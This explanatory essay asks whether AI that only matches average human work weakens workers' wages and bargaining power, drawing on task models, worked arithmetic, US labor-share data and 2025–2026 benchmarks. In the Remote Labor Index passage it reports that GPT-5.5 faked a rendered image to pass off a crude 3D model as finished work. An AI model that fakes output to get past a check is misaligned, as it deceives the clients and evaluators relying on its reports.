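# Does AI That Only Matches Mediocre Human Work Weaken People's Bargaining Power?

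## What are tasks, automation and bargaining power?

Automation means using machines for work that people used to do. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that are barely worth installing. They have argued that workers have more to fear from these than from machines that far outperform people, which are the usual worry, because a so-so technology takes over the work and creates little new wealth to pay for work elsewhere. Brown's *The lure of 'so-so technology,' and how to avoid it* gives the standard examples of self-checkout kiosks in grocery stores and automated customer service over the phone. *Beware the Mediocre Robots!*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, adds chatbots.

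Whether the argument holds for AI that does average rather than expert work depends partly on what counts as harm. Workers can lose pay, or the power to bargain for more, whether or not the economy gains.

### One chatbot, three questions

Take a support agent who earns $23 an hour answering customers of an online shop. (The figures for this agent, here and below, are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.) Her employer can now buy a chatbot that answers about as well as a typical agent. Three things might follow:

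- **Output rises.** The shop serves more customers, or serves the same number at lower cost.
- **The wage falls.** Agents like her earn less per hour than before.
- **The worker loses leverage.** Leverage, or bargaining power, is the ability to obtain a larger part of the gain from working together.

Automation and a loss of bargaining power can each happen without the other. Suppose a chatbot only drafts replies for a shop's customer service agent, who corrects and sends them. She answers more questions, shorter waits bring in more customers, and rival shops want to hire agents who can work this way. Her output has risen without lowering her pay or weakening her bargaining position.

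Now suppose her employer buys nothing, but supermarkets across town install kiosks that save them almost no money. The cashiers who lose their jobs apply for support work, and the going rate drops to $21. Her pay falls even though total output has hardly changed. If support jobs were all alike and easy to find, she had no leverage to lose, as explained below.

Or suppose the shop tests the chatbot, finds it decent but a little too expensive, and leaves it switched off. The shop serves the same customers and pays the same wage. But if she asks for a raise at the next pay review, the manager has the chatbot as an alternative.

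Real employers have taken several of these routes at once. Uber cut 10 percent of its customer service team in favor of AI in July 2026, as Moon (2026) reported in *Uber lays off 10 percent of its customer service team*. That is not the typical case. The research firm Gartner surveyed 275 heads of customer service that summer, and only 21 percent had reduced the number of human agents because of AI, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI’s effect on customer service headcount*. Those that did cut had shed an average of 16.7 percent of their workforce over 18 months. Far more, 45 percent, reported a hiring freeze, and 7 percent had already rehired people after earlier cuts. On the first question the survey is discouraging for employers: just 4 percent had earned the return they expected from AI, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI ROI falls short for customer service*. (A return below expectations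 can still be a return.)

None of these figures measures pay or leverage, but the hiring freezes affect leverage because an agent who threatens to leave needs somewhere to go. If nearly half the employers in her line of work have stopped hiring, her threat is weaker even though nobody has fired her.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation mostly reason about tasks, which are units of work that either a person or a machine can do. A job is a set of tasks. For example, a customer support agent looks up orders, answers routine questions, calms angry customers and decides when to make an exception to the refund policy. A machine may be good at the first two tasks and very bad at the last.

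The model in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) assigns each task to the person or technology that does it at the lowest cost per unit. A person's cost per unit is their hourly wage divided by the amount they do in an hour. A support agent who earns $23 an hour and answers ten routine questions in that time costs $2.30 per question. If a chatbot answers equally well, the firm hands the questions over whether the chatbot costs $2.20 or 20 cents per question.

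The agent loses the same ten questions an hour in both cases. Economists call this the *displacement effect*, the fall in demand for labor when machines take over tasks that people did. The saving is 10 cents in one case and $2.10 in the other. Savings make products cheaper and raise output, which increases demand for labor in the tasks that machines have not taken over. This *productivity effect* is small when the saving is small. So-so automation saves just enough for firms to adopt it.

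Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, illustrates the imbalance with a store checkout where four kiosks and one overseer replace four cashiers. Output per worker rises but employment falls, because the kiosks do not create enough new work for the displaced cashiers. Tawil expects this mostly where demand for the product is fairly fixed. Shoppers, for example, do not buy four times as many groceries because a store has kiosks.

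A third force, the *reinstatement effect*, comes from new tasks that people do better than machines. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, it always raises both the demand for labor and the labor share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers. The Gartner survey contains a small example, since more than half of the service leaders had hired specialists to support their AI projects. The effect can be very large over longer periods. Tawil notes that three in five jobs in 2018 belonged to occupations that had emerged since 1940.

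The labor share should be tracked separately from wages because it can fall while wages rise. If output per worker grows by 10 percent and the hourly wage by 4 percent, workers are better paid but receive a smaller share of output. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) presents a model in which, on its central assumptions, more AI raises output per worker and the wage but shifts income toward the owners of capital. The wage falls only when machines substitute for people much more easily than existing estimates suggest.

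The simplest task models treat tasks as independent, so that a firm can automate one without affecting the rest of the job. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) instead models production as a sequence of tasks, which it calls steps, and distinguishes three ways to do each one. A person can do it by hand. A person can do it with AI and check the result, which the paper calls augmentation. Or AI can do it with nobody checking that particular result, and only this counts as automation. When AI does several tasks in a row, a person needs to check only the last output. So a firm may give AI a task that a person does better, because AI already does the tasks on either side and stopping for a human would cost more than the occasional error.

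How easily a job's tasks can be separated also matters to the person who holds the job. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) write in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that "labor markets price jobs, not tasks." In a weak bundle, the firm can give some tasks to AI and keep a person for a narrower job. In a strong bundle, the tasks can't be separated, so the person stays and AI improves the work. If the agent can judge a refund dispute well only because she has handled the whole conversation, her bundle is fairly strong. If a colleague could take over the dispute using only a transcript, it is weak.

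These bundles can change because firms set the boundaries of jobs by weighing the gains from specialization against the costs of coordination, and AI alters both. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) takes this point from earlier theory. Demirer and colleagues accordingly distinguish a short run, in which job boundaries and wages stay fixed while the firm deploys AI, from a long run, in which both adjust. An unchanged wage in the first year or two after a firm adopts AI is therefore weak evidence of where the wage will settle.

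### What a wage is made of

Task models explain who does the work. Asking why the agent and the shop deal with each other at all helps show where bargaining power comes from.

Suppose, for simplicity, that her job is only to answer questions, and that her ten answers an hour are worth $30 to the shop. If she left, the best job she could get would pay $18 an hour. That is her *outside option*, what she would get if she and the shop failed to agree. If the shop cannot replace her at all, its outside option is worth nothing, because it would get no answers and pay no wage. Any wage between $18 and $30 leaves both sides better off than parting, and the $12 difference is the *surplus*, the gain from working together. At a wage of $23 an hour, she gets $5 of the surplus and the shop gets $7.

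Her $5 is a *worker rent*, the part of a wage above the worker's outside option. Acemoglu and Restrepo write the wage in each task as a base wage, which a worker could earn in a job that pays no rent, times a markup of at least one. The agent's markup would be 23 divided by 18, or about 1.28. They don't count extra pay for dangerous or unpleasant work, or high pay for scarce skills, as rent, so most of a surgeon's salary is not rent. Rents come from things like licensing rules, union contracts, bargaining, and employers who pay above the market rate to keep people working hard.

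Now suppose the chatbot that the shop tested and left switched off answers as well as she does and costs $2.40 per question, slightly more than her $2.30. The shop has no reason to replace her. But if she quit, the chatbot would produce $30 worth of answers an hour for $24, leaving the shop with $6 where it used to have nothing. The shop will therefore no longer pay her more than $24 an hour. Her wage of $23 still suits both sides, so it may survive for a while. But she has lost most of her room to ask for more, because her departure would now cost the shop $1 an hour instead of $7. She is also taking $5 of a surplus that has shrunk to $6, and a manager who notices this may want to renegotiate her wage.

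Leduc and Liu (2019), in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, include this threat in a model of the whole labor market. In their model, the option to automate lowers the wage that workers can bargain for, even though firms leave most vacancies unautomated in any given period. How far the wage falls depends on how firms and workers split the surplus, which bargaining theory describes with a formula.

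The worker's outside option can also get worse. If every shop buys a chatbot, her next-best job may pay $16, or may not exist. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) gives an extreme example in which large firms run by AI undercut the firms that employ people until those firms disappear and wages fall to the outside option. Before that point, even a small employer can hold wages up, so its closure may cost workers more than its share of output would suggest.

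AI does not always weaken the bargaining power of the people who work beside it. Suppose the agent also settles disputes, and the chatbot takes over the routine questions. If every dispute still has to pass through her, each hour of her time now supports many more customers. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* makes the general point that better automation can make a person's labor more valuable as long as the work still needs a person somewhere. The effect on the wage becomes harder to predict once the firm could credibly automate the whole job, because the firm's outside option improves while the worker's contribution may still be gaining value.

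All of this assumes that the worker or the employer loses something when they part, which isn't true in a perfectly competitive labor market. *Imperfect Competition in the Labour Market* (Manning, 2010) describes that market as one where an employer can find any number of equally productive workers at the going wage, and a worker who loses a job can immediately find an identical one at the same pay. If the going wage is $23, the agent's outside option is also $23. She gains nothing by threatening to quit, and the shop gains nothing by threatening to fire her. There are no rents to divide, so bargaining power plays no part.

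Wages can still fall in such a market, but they fall because demand for the work has dropped, as with the cashiers who moved into support jobs. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), workers for whom AI is a perfect substitute earn a wage that is tied, without any negotiation, to the price of AI.

Manning thinks real labor markets are a long way from this ideal. Workers can't easily find another employer who is hiring now and offers the same hours, the same commute and an equally pleasant boss, and firms must select and train whoever they hire. Manning also points out that when people are asked about the most important events of their past year, they rank getting or losing a job second only to births, marriages, divorces and deaths, which would be odd if an identical job were always available. If this is right, most workers have some rent, which they could lose if the firm's outside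 option improved.

### Quitting, striking and being needed by the state

The threat to quit is *individual leverage*. It depends on what one person's departure would cost one employer.

*Collective leverage* is the threat to strike, and it can be strong where individual leverage is weak. A shop with 200 agents can replace one of them in a few weeks but can't replace all 200 by Monday. A chatbot can weaken the threat to strike more than an ordinary supply of job applicants does, because the same software that covers for one absent agent may be able to cover for all 200 on the first morning. Its work only has to be tolerable until the strike ends, so a system too expensive or clumsy for everyday use might still be useful during a strike. The engineer who keeps the chatbot running may gain individual leverage while the agents' union loses collective leverage.

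*Political leverage* is the power a population has over its government because the government needs people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. One shop's chatbot does not affect this leverage, but an economy in which wages were a minor source of income might affect it greatly. Tawil lists among the attractions of AI for employers that it will "never unionize" and requires no payroll taxes. The first concerns workers' collective leverage and the second concerns the state's income, though an employer may see both as the same kind of saving. Evidence that workers are losing one kind of leverage does not establish that they are losing another.

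### Two meanings of "mediocre"

In the claim that mediocre machines are the dangerous ones, "mediocre" means having only a small advantage over people. Marginal Revolution describes robots "only slightly better than humans" as harmful because they replace labor without adding much wealth. In everyday speech, a mediocre chatbot gives so-so answers. Acemoglu's example of the automated phone line fits both senses, because callers dislike it and, as he told Brown, the poor service also limits the cost savings.

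"Mediocre" can mean average quality or a small cost saving, and AI can be mediocre in one sense without being mediocre in the other. A chatbot that answers as well as a typical agent for 20 cents is average in quality but saves a large amount. One that answers superbly for $2.20 may save almost nothing, though customers might value the better answers. If "mediocre" means a small saving, a weak productivity effect follows almost by definition, but if it means average quality, the effect can't be judged without knowing the cost.

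AI can reduce a worker's leverage even when it displaces nobody and its productivity effect is zero. The $2.40 chatbot saves the shop nothing, so no firm would install it, but it still lowers the most the shop would pay the agent from $30 to $24.

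## Why can a barely better machine hurt workers more than a brilliant one?

Once the chatbot costs less than the agent's $2.30 per question, the shop has a reason to install it, and she loses her routine questions. The effect on wages across the economy then depends on how much less the chatbot costs. *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) develops the argument about so-so technologies in a task model.

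A small model of that kind can quantify the argument, but only for output and wages. Everyone in it earns the going rate in a competitive market, so nobody has bargaining power to lose.

### The arithmetic of one more automated task

Suppose producing anything requires a long list of tasks, and producers spend the same amount on each task whatever its price, so they buy twice as much of a task when its price halves. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas bundle. Machines do a share I of the tasks and people do the rest. People therefore receive a share 1 − I of all income, which is called the labor share.

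Let w be the cost of one unit of a task when a person does it, and r the cost when a machine does it. If each person does one unit an hour, w is also the hourly wage. There are L people and K machines, and for now neither number can change. With the machines spread evenly over their tasks and the people over theirs, output is

Y = (K/I)^I × (L/(1 − I))^(1 − I)

Now let machines take over slightly more of the list. The money that producers spend on a task buys w/r times as much of it from machines as it did from people. So, per unit of I,

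change in log output = ln(w/r)

where ln is the natural logarithm. (A rise of 0.01 in a logarithm is a rise of about 1 percent in the thing itself.) Each person's wage is an equal part of labor's income, or (1 − I)Y/L. Automation raises Y but lowers 1 − I, which gives

change in log wage = ln(w/r) − 1/(1 − I)

Here ln(w/r) is the productivity effect and 1/(1 − I) is the displacement effect. The machine's cost, r, appears only in the productivity effect, so displacement harms workers by the same amount however cheap the machine is.

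When machines go from doing 30 percent of an economy's tasks to 31 percent, people's share falls from 70 percent to 69, which by itself lowers wages by about 1.4 percent. If the machine costs 10 percent less than the person, like a chatbot that answers for $2.07 instead of $2.30, output rises by only about 0.11 percent and wages fall by about 1.3 percent. If it costs 90 percent less, like a chatbot that answers for 23 cents, output rises by about 2.3 percent and wages rise by about 0.9 percent.

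With the 10 percent saving, nearly all of the machine owners' gain comes from workers. For every $100 of income in the economy, workers lose about 93 cents and owners gain about $1.03.

In this model, automation raises wages only if ln(w/r) is greater than 1/0.7, which means the person must cost more than about 4.2 times as much as the machine. For the support agent, the chatbot would have to answer a question for less than 55 cents. At a dollar per answer, it would cut the cost by more than half but still lower wages.

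The damage is limited, though, because machine time becomes more expensive and wages fall as a fixed number of machines spreads over more tasks. Once machines do about 32 percent of tasks, the 10 percent saving is gone and firms have no reason to automate further, even if machines could do the remaining tasks equally well. By then wages have fallen by about 3 percent.

### If firms can get more machines

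The fall in wages depends most on the assumption that the number of machines is fixed. But firms can order more machines, and software is easier to copy than a welding robot, although it still needs computers to run on.

Suppose instead that investors will supply any number of machines as long as each one earns a fixed return. Economists describe capital as perfectly elastic in this case. Competition forces firms to pass on what they save by automating. None of the saving can go to the owners of machines, whose return can't change, so all of it goes to workers. Formally, the cost of a unit of output is r^I × w^(1 − I). If that cost and r both stay constant while I rises, w has to adjust, and

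change in log wage = ln(w/r)/(1 − I)

This is never negative, because firms automate a task only when the machine costs no more than the person. The table compares the results for the same one percent of tasks.

| Machine's cost | Supply of machines | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% below the person's | Fixed | +0.11% | −1.3% | 70% to 69% |
| 10% below the person's | Elastic | +1.6% | +0.15% | 70% to 69% |
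| 90% below the person's | Fixed | +2.3% | +0.9% | 70% to 69% |
| 90% below the person's | Elastic | +4.7% | +3.3% | 70% to 69% |

With elastic capital, the barely better machine no longer hurts workers on average, but it raises their pay by almost nothing, while the brilliant machine raises it substantially. The labor share falls by the same amount in every row. In the elastic cases, most of the extra output goes to pay for the machines. With the 10 percent saving, that is about $1.50 of every $1.60 in new output.

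The effect on wages depends heavily on how quickly an economy could move from the fixed case to the elastic one. With the 10 percent saving, automating that one percent of tasks requires nearly 5 percent more machines, and wages could be below their old level until firms have them.

The 0.15 percent gain is also fragile. If extra demand pushes the rent for machines from $100 a month to $100.35, workers' gain is gone. With the tenfold saving, the rent would have to reach almost $108 to wipe out their gain. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) studies this kind of intermediate case, in which automation raises the return on wealth. The higher return takes up gains that would otherwise have gone to workers, so wages can stagnate. The paper also finds that the relevant measures of return have risen over time. For so-so automation, an average wage effect slightly above or below zero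 therefore seems more realistic than the 1.3 percent fall or a dependable gain.

### Must workers gain on average?

The result for elastic capital also holds in much more general models. *Robot arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2019) shows that new technology is unlikely to lower the wages of all workers. It raises the average wage if investment goods, such as machines and buildings, become cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they appear to have done in the data.

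The simplest version of the proof, which appears in the earlier draft, Caselli and Manning's *Robot Arithmetic* (2017), has one good and one type of worker. Labor receives whatever remains of output after firms have paid for materials and capital:

total wages = output − materials − (interest rate + depreciation) × capital

When technology improves, firms change how much material and capital they use. They were already using each up to the point where the last unit only just paid for itself, so small adjustments add as much to costs as to output. The net gain is therefore the extra output that the new technology itself makes possible, and all of it goes to labor. The proof holds whether the improvement automates a task or speeds up an old machine.

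This result assumes that doubling all inputs doubles output, markets are perfectly competitive, and the interest rate stays constant. Caselli and Manning find that, with many goods and many types of workers, at least one type of worker must gain even if investment goods become relatively more expensive.

Caselli and Manning also describe how the result could fail. If robots needed a rare earth metal in short supply, the owners of the metal could collect the gains. Wages could fall if technology let firms raise their prices further above cost, or if the interest rate rose. In 2017 they saw no clear reason why new technology would raise the interest rate, but Moll and colleagues have since proposed one.

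The proof compares one settled state of the economy with another and leaves out the years in between, which may be most of a career. It also doesn't address bargaining power, because it assumes perfectly competitive markets, where workers have no rents (pay above what they could earn elsewhere) to lose.

### Workers who cannot switch jobs

An average can rise while many people lose. Suppose the workforce consists of two equal groups, clerks and carers, who earn the same wage. Each group does 35 percent of all tasks, and neither can do the other's job. Firms can get as many machines as they want at a constant cost. Machines then take over one percent of all tasks, all of them previously done by clerks.

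With a 10 percent saving, clerks' wages fall by about 1.3 percent and carers' wages rise by about 1.6 percent, but the average wage rises by 0.15 percent. Clerks lose because they have fewer tasks to share among themselves, while carers gain because the same share of a larger output goes to their tasks. With a tenfold saving, clerks' wages rise by about 1.9 percent and carers' by about 4.7 percent. Clerks break even when a clerk costs about 2.7 times as much as the machine.

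So elastic capital protects the average worker from so-so automation, but not the workers whom that automation displaces. In *Automation*, a review of the field, Restrepo (2023) finds in a more general model that an exposed group's real wage can fall only if its members can't easily move to other tasks and the saving is small. If clerks could retrain as carers overnight at no cost, both groups would gain the same 0.15 percent. Caselli and Manning reach the same conclusion for workers who can freely choose their occupation.

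Moving is often hard. Restrepo describes what happened when American cities mechanized their telephone exchanges between 1920 and 1940. The number of young women working as operators dropped by 50 to 80 percent as soon as a city switched over. Among women who already had the job, employment later fell by 8 percentage points, and those who found other work generally had to take lower-paying occupations. Younger women who had not yet started work were no less likely to find jobs than before, although some of those jobs may have paid less. (Today's beginners could be the exposed group instead, if AI takes over junior tasks.)

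Industrial robots allow a rough test of whether the size of the productivity gain matters. Restrepo reports that each additional robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs in exposed regions of Germany and two to three in those of the United States. In the American regions, wages and total employment fell relative to other regions. In the German ones, total employment did not fall, because young people found work in business services. Restrepo suggests the outcomes differed because productivity gains were larger in Germany and stayed closer to the affected regions, while displacement was similar in both countries. This fits the so-so argument, but the two countries also differ in training, unions and much else, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

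Evidence from single firms can be misleading about how automation affects workers. Most studies find that firms hire more people after they buy robots. French manufacturers with robots, for example, increased employment by about 10 percent while their labor share fell. But these firms grew partly by taking customers from rivals without robots, and Restrepo points out that their hiring is therefore weak evidence of what happened to displaced workers or to wages overall.

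### What changed in the United States after 1987

The model does not show how much so-so automation has happened. Acemoglu and Restrepo approached that question in 2019 by breaking down growth in US labor demand, which they measured as total real wages divided by population. The table shows yearly rates in percent.

| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in labor demand | 2.5 | 1.33 |
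| Productivity effect | +2.4 | +1.54 |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47 | +0.35 |

Smaller influences, such as shifts between industries, account for the difference. In the earlier period, new tasks almost exactly offset the ones that machines took over, and labor demand grew about as fast as productivity. After 1987, displacement sped up and reinstatement slowed. In manufacturing, displacement reached about 1.1 percent a year.

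A wave of so-so automation would produce this pattern of more displacement and less productivity growth. But the largest change in the table is the productivity slowdown. Growth in labor demand fell by about 1.2 percentage points. The weaker productivity effect accounts for nearly three quarters of that drop, and faster displacement for about a fifth. Productivity growth can slow for many reasons unrelated to mediocre machines, and the table can't separate them. Small savings from automation could be one reason, and the savings might be small partly because firms automate to escape worker rents.

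Acemoglu and Restrepo infer displacement from changes in each industry's labor share. They subtract the part that changes in wages and the cost of capital can explain, then attribute the rest to automation or new tasks. Anything else that reduces the labor share, such as weaker unions or firms with more power to raise prices, could therefore be counted as displacement.

Restrepo replies that the increased use of industrial robots, specialized machinery and specialized software can explain about half of the decline in labor shares across US industries from 1987 to 2016, and that the link remains after controlling for price markups, sales concentration and falling union membership. He also notes that most of the decline took place in manufacturing, where estimated markups rose least. Automation is therefore a credible cause of a large part of the decline, but bargaining power and other causes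 could account for the rest.

A second weakness is that, to separate displacement from reinstatement, Acemoglu and Restrepo assume an industry either automates or creates new tasks in any five-year window, but not both. If banks installed cash machines and hired financial advisers in the same five years, the table would show only the net effect. Both effects could therefore be larger than the table shows, and some of the apparent speedup in displacement could come from industries doing both at once less often.

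The typical firm's labor share has not fallen since the 1980s, even though the national one has. This would be odd if automation were spreading everywhere. Restrepo argues that automating a task has a fixed cost, which large firms can afford more easily. The national labor share then falls because a few big firms automate and grow, while the median firm carries on as before. A model with such a cost can reproduce these facts, but that doesn't rule out other explanations for the rise of big firms.

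Restrepo, one of the two people who developed the decomposition, also concedes that existing research can't clearly answer whether automation has accelerated since the 1980s. The difference between 0.48 and 0.70 in the displacement row therefore looks more like a plausible estimate than a measurement.

Estimates of the overall effect on wages also show a small average gain and large losses for some workers. Restrepo reports that, by his and Acemoglu's calculation, automation since 1980 raised the general level of US wages by about 6 percent. Over the same period, workers in the bottom and middle of the wage distribution lost 20 to 30 percent of their tasks to automation, while people with postgraduate degrees lost almost none. Wages for groups that lost 10 percent more of their tasks fell by about 15 percent relative to those of other groups. A relative fall isn't necessarily a fall in real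 pay, but a 6 percent gain over more than three decades doesn't offset much.

### Can a falling labor share raise wages?

The labor share falls in all four rows of the numerical example, but the wage falls in only one. Autor and Kausik (2026) make a much stronger claim about real economies in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimating that the falling labor share contributed about 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. They also estimate that in all twelve industrialized countries they examined, the labor share is still above the level that would maximize wages, so further automation should raise average pay.

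They start from the fact that the average wage equals output per hour times the labor share. Automation raises output but lowers the labor share. They prove that the labor share that maximizes wages depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work. More automation raises wages when the labor share is above that level and lowers them when it is below.

Wages peak in this way in the small model. With a fixed number of machines that start out ten times cheaper than people, wages rise until machines do about 43 percent of tasks, reaching about 6 percent above their starting level. They then fall because the machines are spread across so many tasks that automating another one saves too little to raise wages. Autor and Kausik derive the same condition for a wage gain as in the small model. With a labor share of 70 percent, this condition requires the person to cost about 4.2 times as much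 as the machine.

Autor and Kausik's theorem therefore doesn't contradict the so-so argument. They themselves say the challenge to workers is particularly acute when automation is so-so. Any disagreement is about how much automation has saved in practice, and their estimate of that is hard to accept.

For the United States, they find that a 1 percent fall in the labor share, say from 60 percent to 59.4, raises wages by 2.4 percent. The share fell by about 0.1 percent a year, which would raise wages by roughly 0.24 percent a year. For wages to rise that much while workers' share shrinks, output has to rise by more than 5 percent for each percentage point of income that moves from labor to capital. In the small model, that corresponds to machines doing newly automated tasks for about one two-hundredth of what people cost.

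Some software may be that cheap, but researchers have inferred much smaller savings for robots, which are a better than mediocre technology. In a worked example based on European firms, Restrepo finds that robots cut costs by about 70 percent in the tasks they took over. A worker therefore cost a little over three times as much as a robot in those tasks, which is below the 4.2 threshold. At that ratio, robots would lower the average wage slightly if capital were fixed and raise it if capital were elastic.

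The gap comes mostly from one term in Autor and Kausik's formula, the logarithm of capital per hour worked, which depends on the unit used to measure capital. If there is $200 of capital for each hour of work, the logarithm is about 5.3, and a shift toward capital appears to raise output enormously. If the same capital is expressed as 0.2 thousand dollars, the logarithm is about −1.6, and the same shift appears to lower output. A change of units would harmlessly rescale the productivity term if the labor share never moved, but the purpose of the exercise is to find out what happens when it does. Autor and Kausik convert yen, pounds and kronor into euros to make the countries comparable, but the choice between euros and thousands of euros is still arbitrary.

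This doesn't affect the theorem, but it makes the 16 percent figure weak evidence about past automation. The estimates for the other eleven countries also come from shorter records and a much less precise fit. In those countries the labor share rose on average between 1995 and 2021, and Autor and Kausik use the same formula to calculate that this rise held wage growth back by about 6 percent.

They also note that a higher average wage can hide lower wages in some sectors, and that a lower labor share means more inequality because few people own much capital. They assume that new products, new methods or more capital caused the labor share to fall. They would expect wages to fall directly, with no increase in output to make up for it, if the labor share had instead fallen because firms gained market power or took a larger part of the gains from workers.

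## Is average-quality AI a small gain, and what changes as it improves?

How much average-quality AI saves depends on the cost of getting acceptable work from it, and running the software may be a small part of that cost.

### The full cost of an acceptable result

A firm that uses AI for a task pays to run it, to check its output and to redo whatever fails the check. It also bears the cost of errors the check misses. The expected cost of those errors is how often they happen times the average damage each one does. The full cost of an acceptable result includes all of these. People make mistakes too, so a fair comparison adds the cost of their errors to their wages.

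The support agent's routine questions cost $2.30 each to answer. Suppose a chatbot answers them for 2.3 cents each, is exactly as accurate as she is, and, like her, has nobody checking its answers. Both get one answer in fifty wrong, and a wrong answer costs $5 to correct, which adds an average of 10 cents per question. The full cost is then $2.40 for the agent and about 12 cents for the chatbot. Errors reduce the chatbot's cost advantage from a hundredfold to about twentyfold, but that is still far above the 4.2-fold gap at which automation raises the average wage even when the number of machines is fixed. This chatbot is therefore far from so-so automation, even though its answers are only average in quality.

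Refund disputes are harder. Suppose the agent settles five an hour, so each costs $4.60, and she gets 2 percent of them wrong. Each wrong decision costs another $60. The chatbot proposes a decision for 5 cents but gets 10 percent wrong. To check a proposal, the agent has to read the whole conversation, which takes nine minutes, compared with the twelve she needs to settle a dispute herself. She catches eight errors in ten and settles those disputes herself.

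| Cost per dispute | Agent alone | Chatbot, agent checks | Chatbot alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the work | $4.60 | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Checking | none | $3.45 | none |
| Redoing | none | $0.37 | none |
| Errors that get through | $1.20 | $1.20 | $6.00 |
| **Full cost** | **$5.80** | **$5.07** | **$6.05** |
| Part the shop pays, if customers bear two thirds of the damage | $5.00 | $4.27 | $2.05 |

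With the check, the chatbot's decisions are as accurate as the agent's, but the shop saves only 13 percent. The agent still spends about ten minutes on each dispute, so there is also little displacement. A small saving is dangerous mainly when it comes with a lot of displacement, which would require the shop to drop the checker as well. The shop has no reason to do that, because the unchecked chatbot costs more than the agent when all costs are counted.

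### When customers pay for the errors

The last row of the table shows how the shop could still profit from the unchecked chatbot. Suppose $40 of the $60 damage falls on the customer, who never gets a refund they were owed or spends an evening arguing for it. The shop then saves $2.95 per dispute by leaving everything to the chatbot, but customers lose $3.20, so together they are 25 cents worse off. The agent also loses all their work on disputes. This is worse than so-so automation because the combined saving, which should create demand for labor elsewhere, is negative.

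Self-checkout shifts costs in another way, by having shoppers do the scanning. The store saves a minute of a cashier's time, and the shopper supplies a minute, perhaps a slower one, for nothing. Phone menus use up callers' time in a similar way. Statistics on output record the store's saving but not the shopper's minutes, so automation of this kind can look more productive than it is. (If the store cuts its prices, shoppers get some of the loss back.)

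Competition should discourage firms from doing this where customers can judge the service in advance and leave easily. It works less well for after-sales support, since most people find out how good the support is only after they have paid.

In February 2024, the payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of customer service chats in its first month. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and matching human agents on customer satisfaction. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost, that this had lowered quality, and that it was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. The reversal was only partial, because Klarna kept the assistant. Satisfaction scores had looked fine at the start, perhaps because poor service in a few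 difficult chats barely changes an average that includes millions of easy ones.

### How mediocre is AI in late 2026?

AI now performs well above expert level on some problems. The model in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. Few employers pay for that kind of mathematics, so benchmarks built from ordinary paid work are better evidence about wages.

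OpenAI's GDPval benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which call for work such as documents, spreadsheets and presentations. According to the research group Epoch AI, a specialist ranks one unlabeled piece of work from the model against one from a human expert. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9 percent of these comparisons in December 2025 (Arora 2025, *GDPVAL*). The human experts were experienced professionals, so the model would presumably have beaten typical workers more often.

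In the same month that GPT-5.2 equaled or beat professionals on most office tasks, it produced work that a reasonable client would accept on only 2.5 percent of the projects in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The index consists of whole projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as 3D models, animations and floor plans. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

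Both results are now old. The current version of GDPval, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, ranks models only against each other, with Claude Opus 5.5 in first place. It doesn't update the 2025 comparison with people, so the 2025 score probably understates how newer models would do. The Remote Labor Index still compares models with human work, and its best result had risen to 15.8 percent by July 2026, for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic has released stronger models since then.

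The Center allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, which gives a rough idea of the full cost. If every project had used the whole budget, each acceptable piece of work would have cost about $950, because fewer than one in six passed. The freelancers charged an average of $633. The AI's actual cost is lower than $950, since the Center set the limit so that most projects would finish below it. A sensible firm would also reduce the cost by using AI only for the kinds of project it does well, which were mainly audio work, image generation, report writing and data retrieval when the index began. AI could save a great deal in those areas even if it saved nothing across the whole freelance market.

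None of this includes the cost of finding out which projects passed. The Center tried to automate that step with an AI judge, tuned to match human evaluators' verdicts on older models. The judge was far too lenient on newer models. For example, it passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture was supposed to come from a 3D model, but a checker had to open the 3D file to see that the model was only a crude, untextured shape.

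Occasional failures on easy questions also make AI work laborious to check. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that people find simple, in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8 percent when they had to answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each.

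That doesn't show that AI is less reliable than people. Individual human raters got 90.8 percent of the original questions right, fewer than the best models did, even though the researchers had kept only questions that some model had failed and at least three of four people had solved. The raters also didn't have to be right sixteen times in a row. If their mistakes were random, they would manage that about one time in five, though real mistakes probably cluster on particular questions.

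AI's mistakes are hard to anticipate, which is a larger problem for an employer. In most groups of four variants where one of the better models failed, it failed on only one, so a successful trial on similar cases is only weak reassurance. Adding a second AI may not help much, because different models often fail on the same variant. Models also tended to do best on the kinds of question that people found hardest, so a supervisor's instincts about where to look for mistakes are a poor guide.

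"Mediocre" is still accurate for work that depends on precise vision, such as counting objects in a photo or judging positions on a plan. Visual errors made up 73 percent of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues studied. The word also fits most projects that combine drawings, 3D models and video, at least up to mid-2026. It is out of date for self-contained written work, calculation and mathematics. In tasks like the refund disputes, AI may do the work well but still save little, because checking takes nearly as long as doing the work.

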